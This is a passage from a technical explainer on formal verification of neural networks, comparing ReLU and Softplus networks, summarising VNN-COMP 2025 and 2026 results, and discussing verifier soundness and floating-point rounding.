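Shi and colleagues did not test Softplus. The closest activation they tested is GELU, since it also resembles a rounded ReLU. On ranges that include zero, they bound GELU the same way, with a chord above and tangents below.

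A fair comparison with ReLU is difficult because the paper's only pure ReLU network had a different architecture and was tested on 1,000 images without the same filtering. The verifier succeeded on 46.2 percent of those images. Small vision transformers give a more direct comparison because they contain both ReLU units and smooth operations. For one of these, the number of images verified rose from 1 without splitting to 47 when the verifier could split only ReLU units, and to 49 when it could split every nonlinear operation. In the other three transformers, letting it split the smooth operations also added only one or two images. Most of the gain in the transformers came from splitting ReLU units, although this may depend on how those networks use their smooth operations.

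### What current verifiers can solve

Developers compare verifiers each year at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95 percent. That percentage overstates how well it does on large networks, because 1,080 of the problems use text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

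The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks, including several from the secondary track.

| Benchmark | Nonlinear operations | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | ReLU | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | ReLU | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet images | ReLU | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 images | ReLU, max pooling | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
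| Distribution shift | ReLU, sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 100% |
| Power grids | ReLU, sigmoid, trigonometric | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 91.3% |
| Vision transformers | ReLU, softmax and others | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

The time limit was 116 seconds per problem for collision avoidance and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers. The last three benchmarks exclude problems that simple bounds could solve.

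In these benchmarks, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every VGGNet16 problem, some of which allow only one pixel to change, but failed on over a third of the problems for transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The collision-avoidance networks are the ones Katz and colleagues used in 2017, when some of the problems took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within the time limit.

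A benchmark called Relusplitter tests the effect of undecided units more directly. It rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided units. One way to do this is to replace a unit that is always on, with an input $z$ between 1 and 3, by

$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z).$$

This still equals $z$, but both new units are undecided, so the number of undecided units depends partly on how a network represents its function. On a mix of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7 percent of the problems and the next best tool solved 35 percent.

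Several benchmarks include smooth operations, but none of the 2025 networks uses Softplus. The results therefore show that general verifiers can handle some smooth networks, but not how they would perform on networks trained for curvature certificates.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition, with 3,618 problems and a total time budget of 147.5 hours per tool. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It combines triangle-style bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor.

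### Benchmarks built from 3-SAT formulas

VNN-COMP also includes networks with one hidden layer that encode 3-SAT formulas, using gadgets like those in the hardness proof. The 2025 set had 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

Three tools solved all 100 problems. This doesn't conflict with NP-completeness, because ordinary SAT solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily. A fourth tool, PyRAT, found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved unsatisfiability for only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. This reflects the asymmetry between "yes" and "no" answers described earlier.

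These networks mainly serve to catch errors, since the correct answers are known in advance. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains only problems with hidden violations. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the 2025 main track, wrongly reported 12 of the 50 problems as safe, and another tool, CORA, wrongly reported 18. A verifier that is complete in theory can therefore still give wrong answers because of a bug or rounding.

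### Real arithmetic and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of an idealised network that computes without rounding. The deployed network does round, so even the order of additions can change its result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that these differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs.

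The smooth function SoftSign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, always increases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function increasing would not hold for this implementation.

Verifying the program code itself would avoid the mismatch, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, including networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers in 11 percent of cases and incorrect answers in 3 percent.

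Rounding also affects whether an input violates a property. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that did so on one type of hardware but not on another. For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules to require that a violating input lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output in a fixed reference environment violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input receives credit, but the result cannot count against another tool that reported the property as proved.

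Switching to Softplus does not solve this problem. ReLU only compares its input with zero, while Softplus computes an exponential and a logarithm, whose rounding depends on the software library. A curvature certificate also relies on a computed margin, gradient and curvature bound. For either kind of certificate to apply to the deployed network, a verifier has to bound the rounding errors and subtract their effect from the margin. PyRAT includes rounding in its bounds when it runs on a CPU.

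### Choosing between the two routes

Direct verification is usually better for a ReLU network that must be certified as it is. It needs no substitute network, it can find violations as well as prove robustness, and it can handle any property that linear inequalities can express. It is sensible to try an attack and a fast relaxation first, then use branch-and-bound on the inputs they leave undecided. If the search runs out of time, the user can still certify a smaller radius.

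If the network is still to be designed, training can make either route easier. Salman and colleagues note that mixed-integer verification is fast on networks trained with a relaxation and much slower on ordinary ones. A designer can therefore keep ReLU and train for tight bounds, or choose Softplus and penalise curvature. Softplus is most attractive for ℓ2 balls and networks of moderate depth, especially when many inputs need certificates quickly. Singla and Feizi's method took less than a second per MNIST image, while a hard branch-and-bound problem can time out without an answer. For ℓ∞ balls around images, ReLU with linear relaxations is more attractive because of the dimension factor in the curvature bound.

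On a Softplus network, a verifier can try the curvature certificate first and use branch-and-bound where it fails, although each split leaves some error. There is limited evidence for preferring one approach on a new network, because Singla and Feizi compared their certificates with other incomplete methods, not with branch-and-bound.
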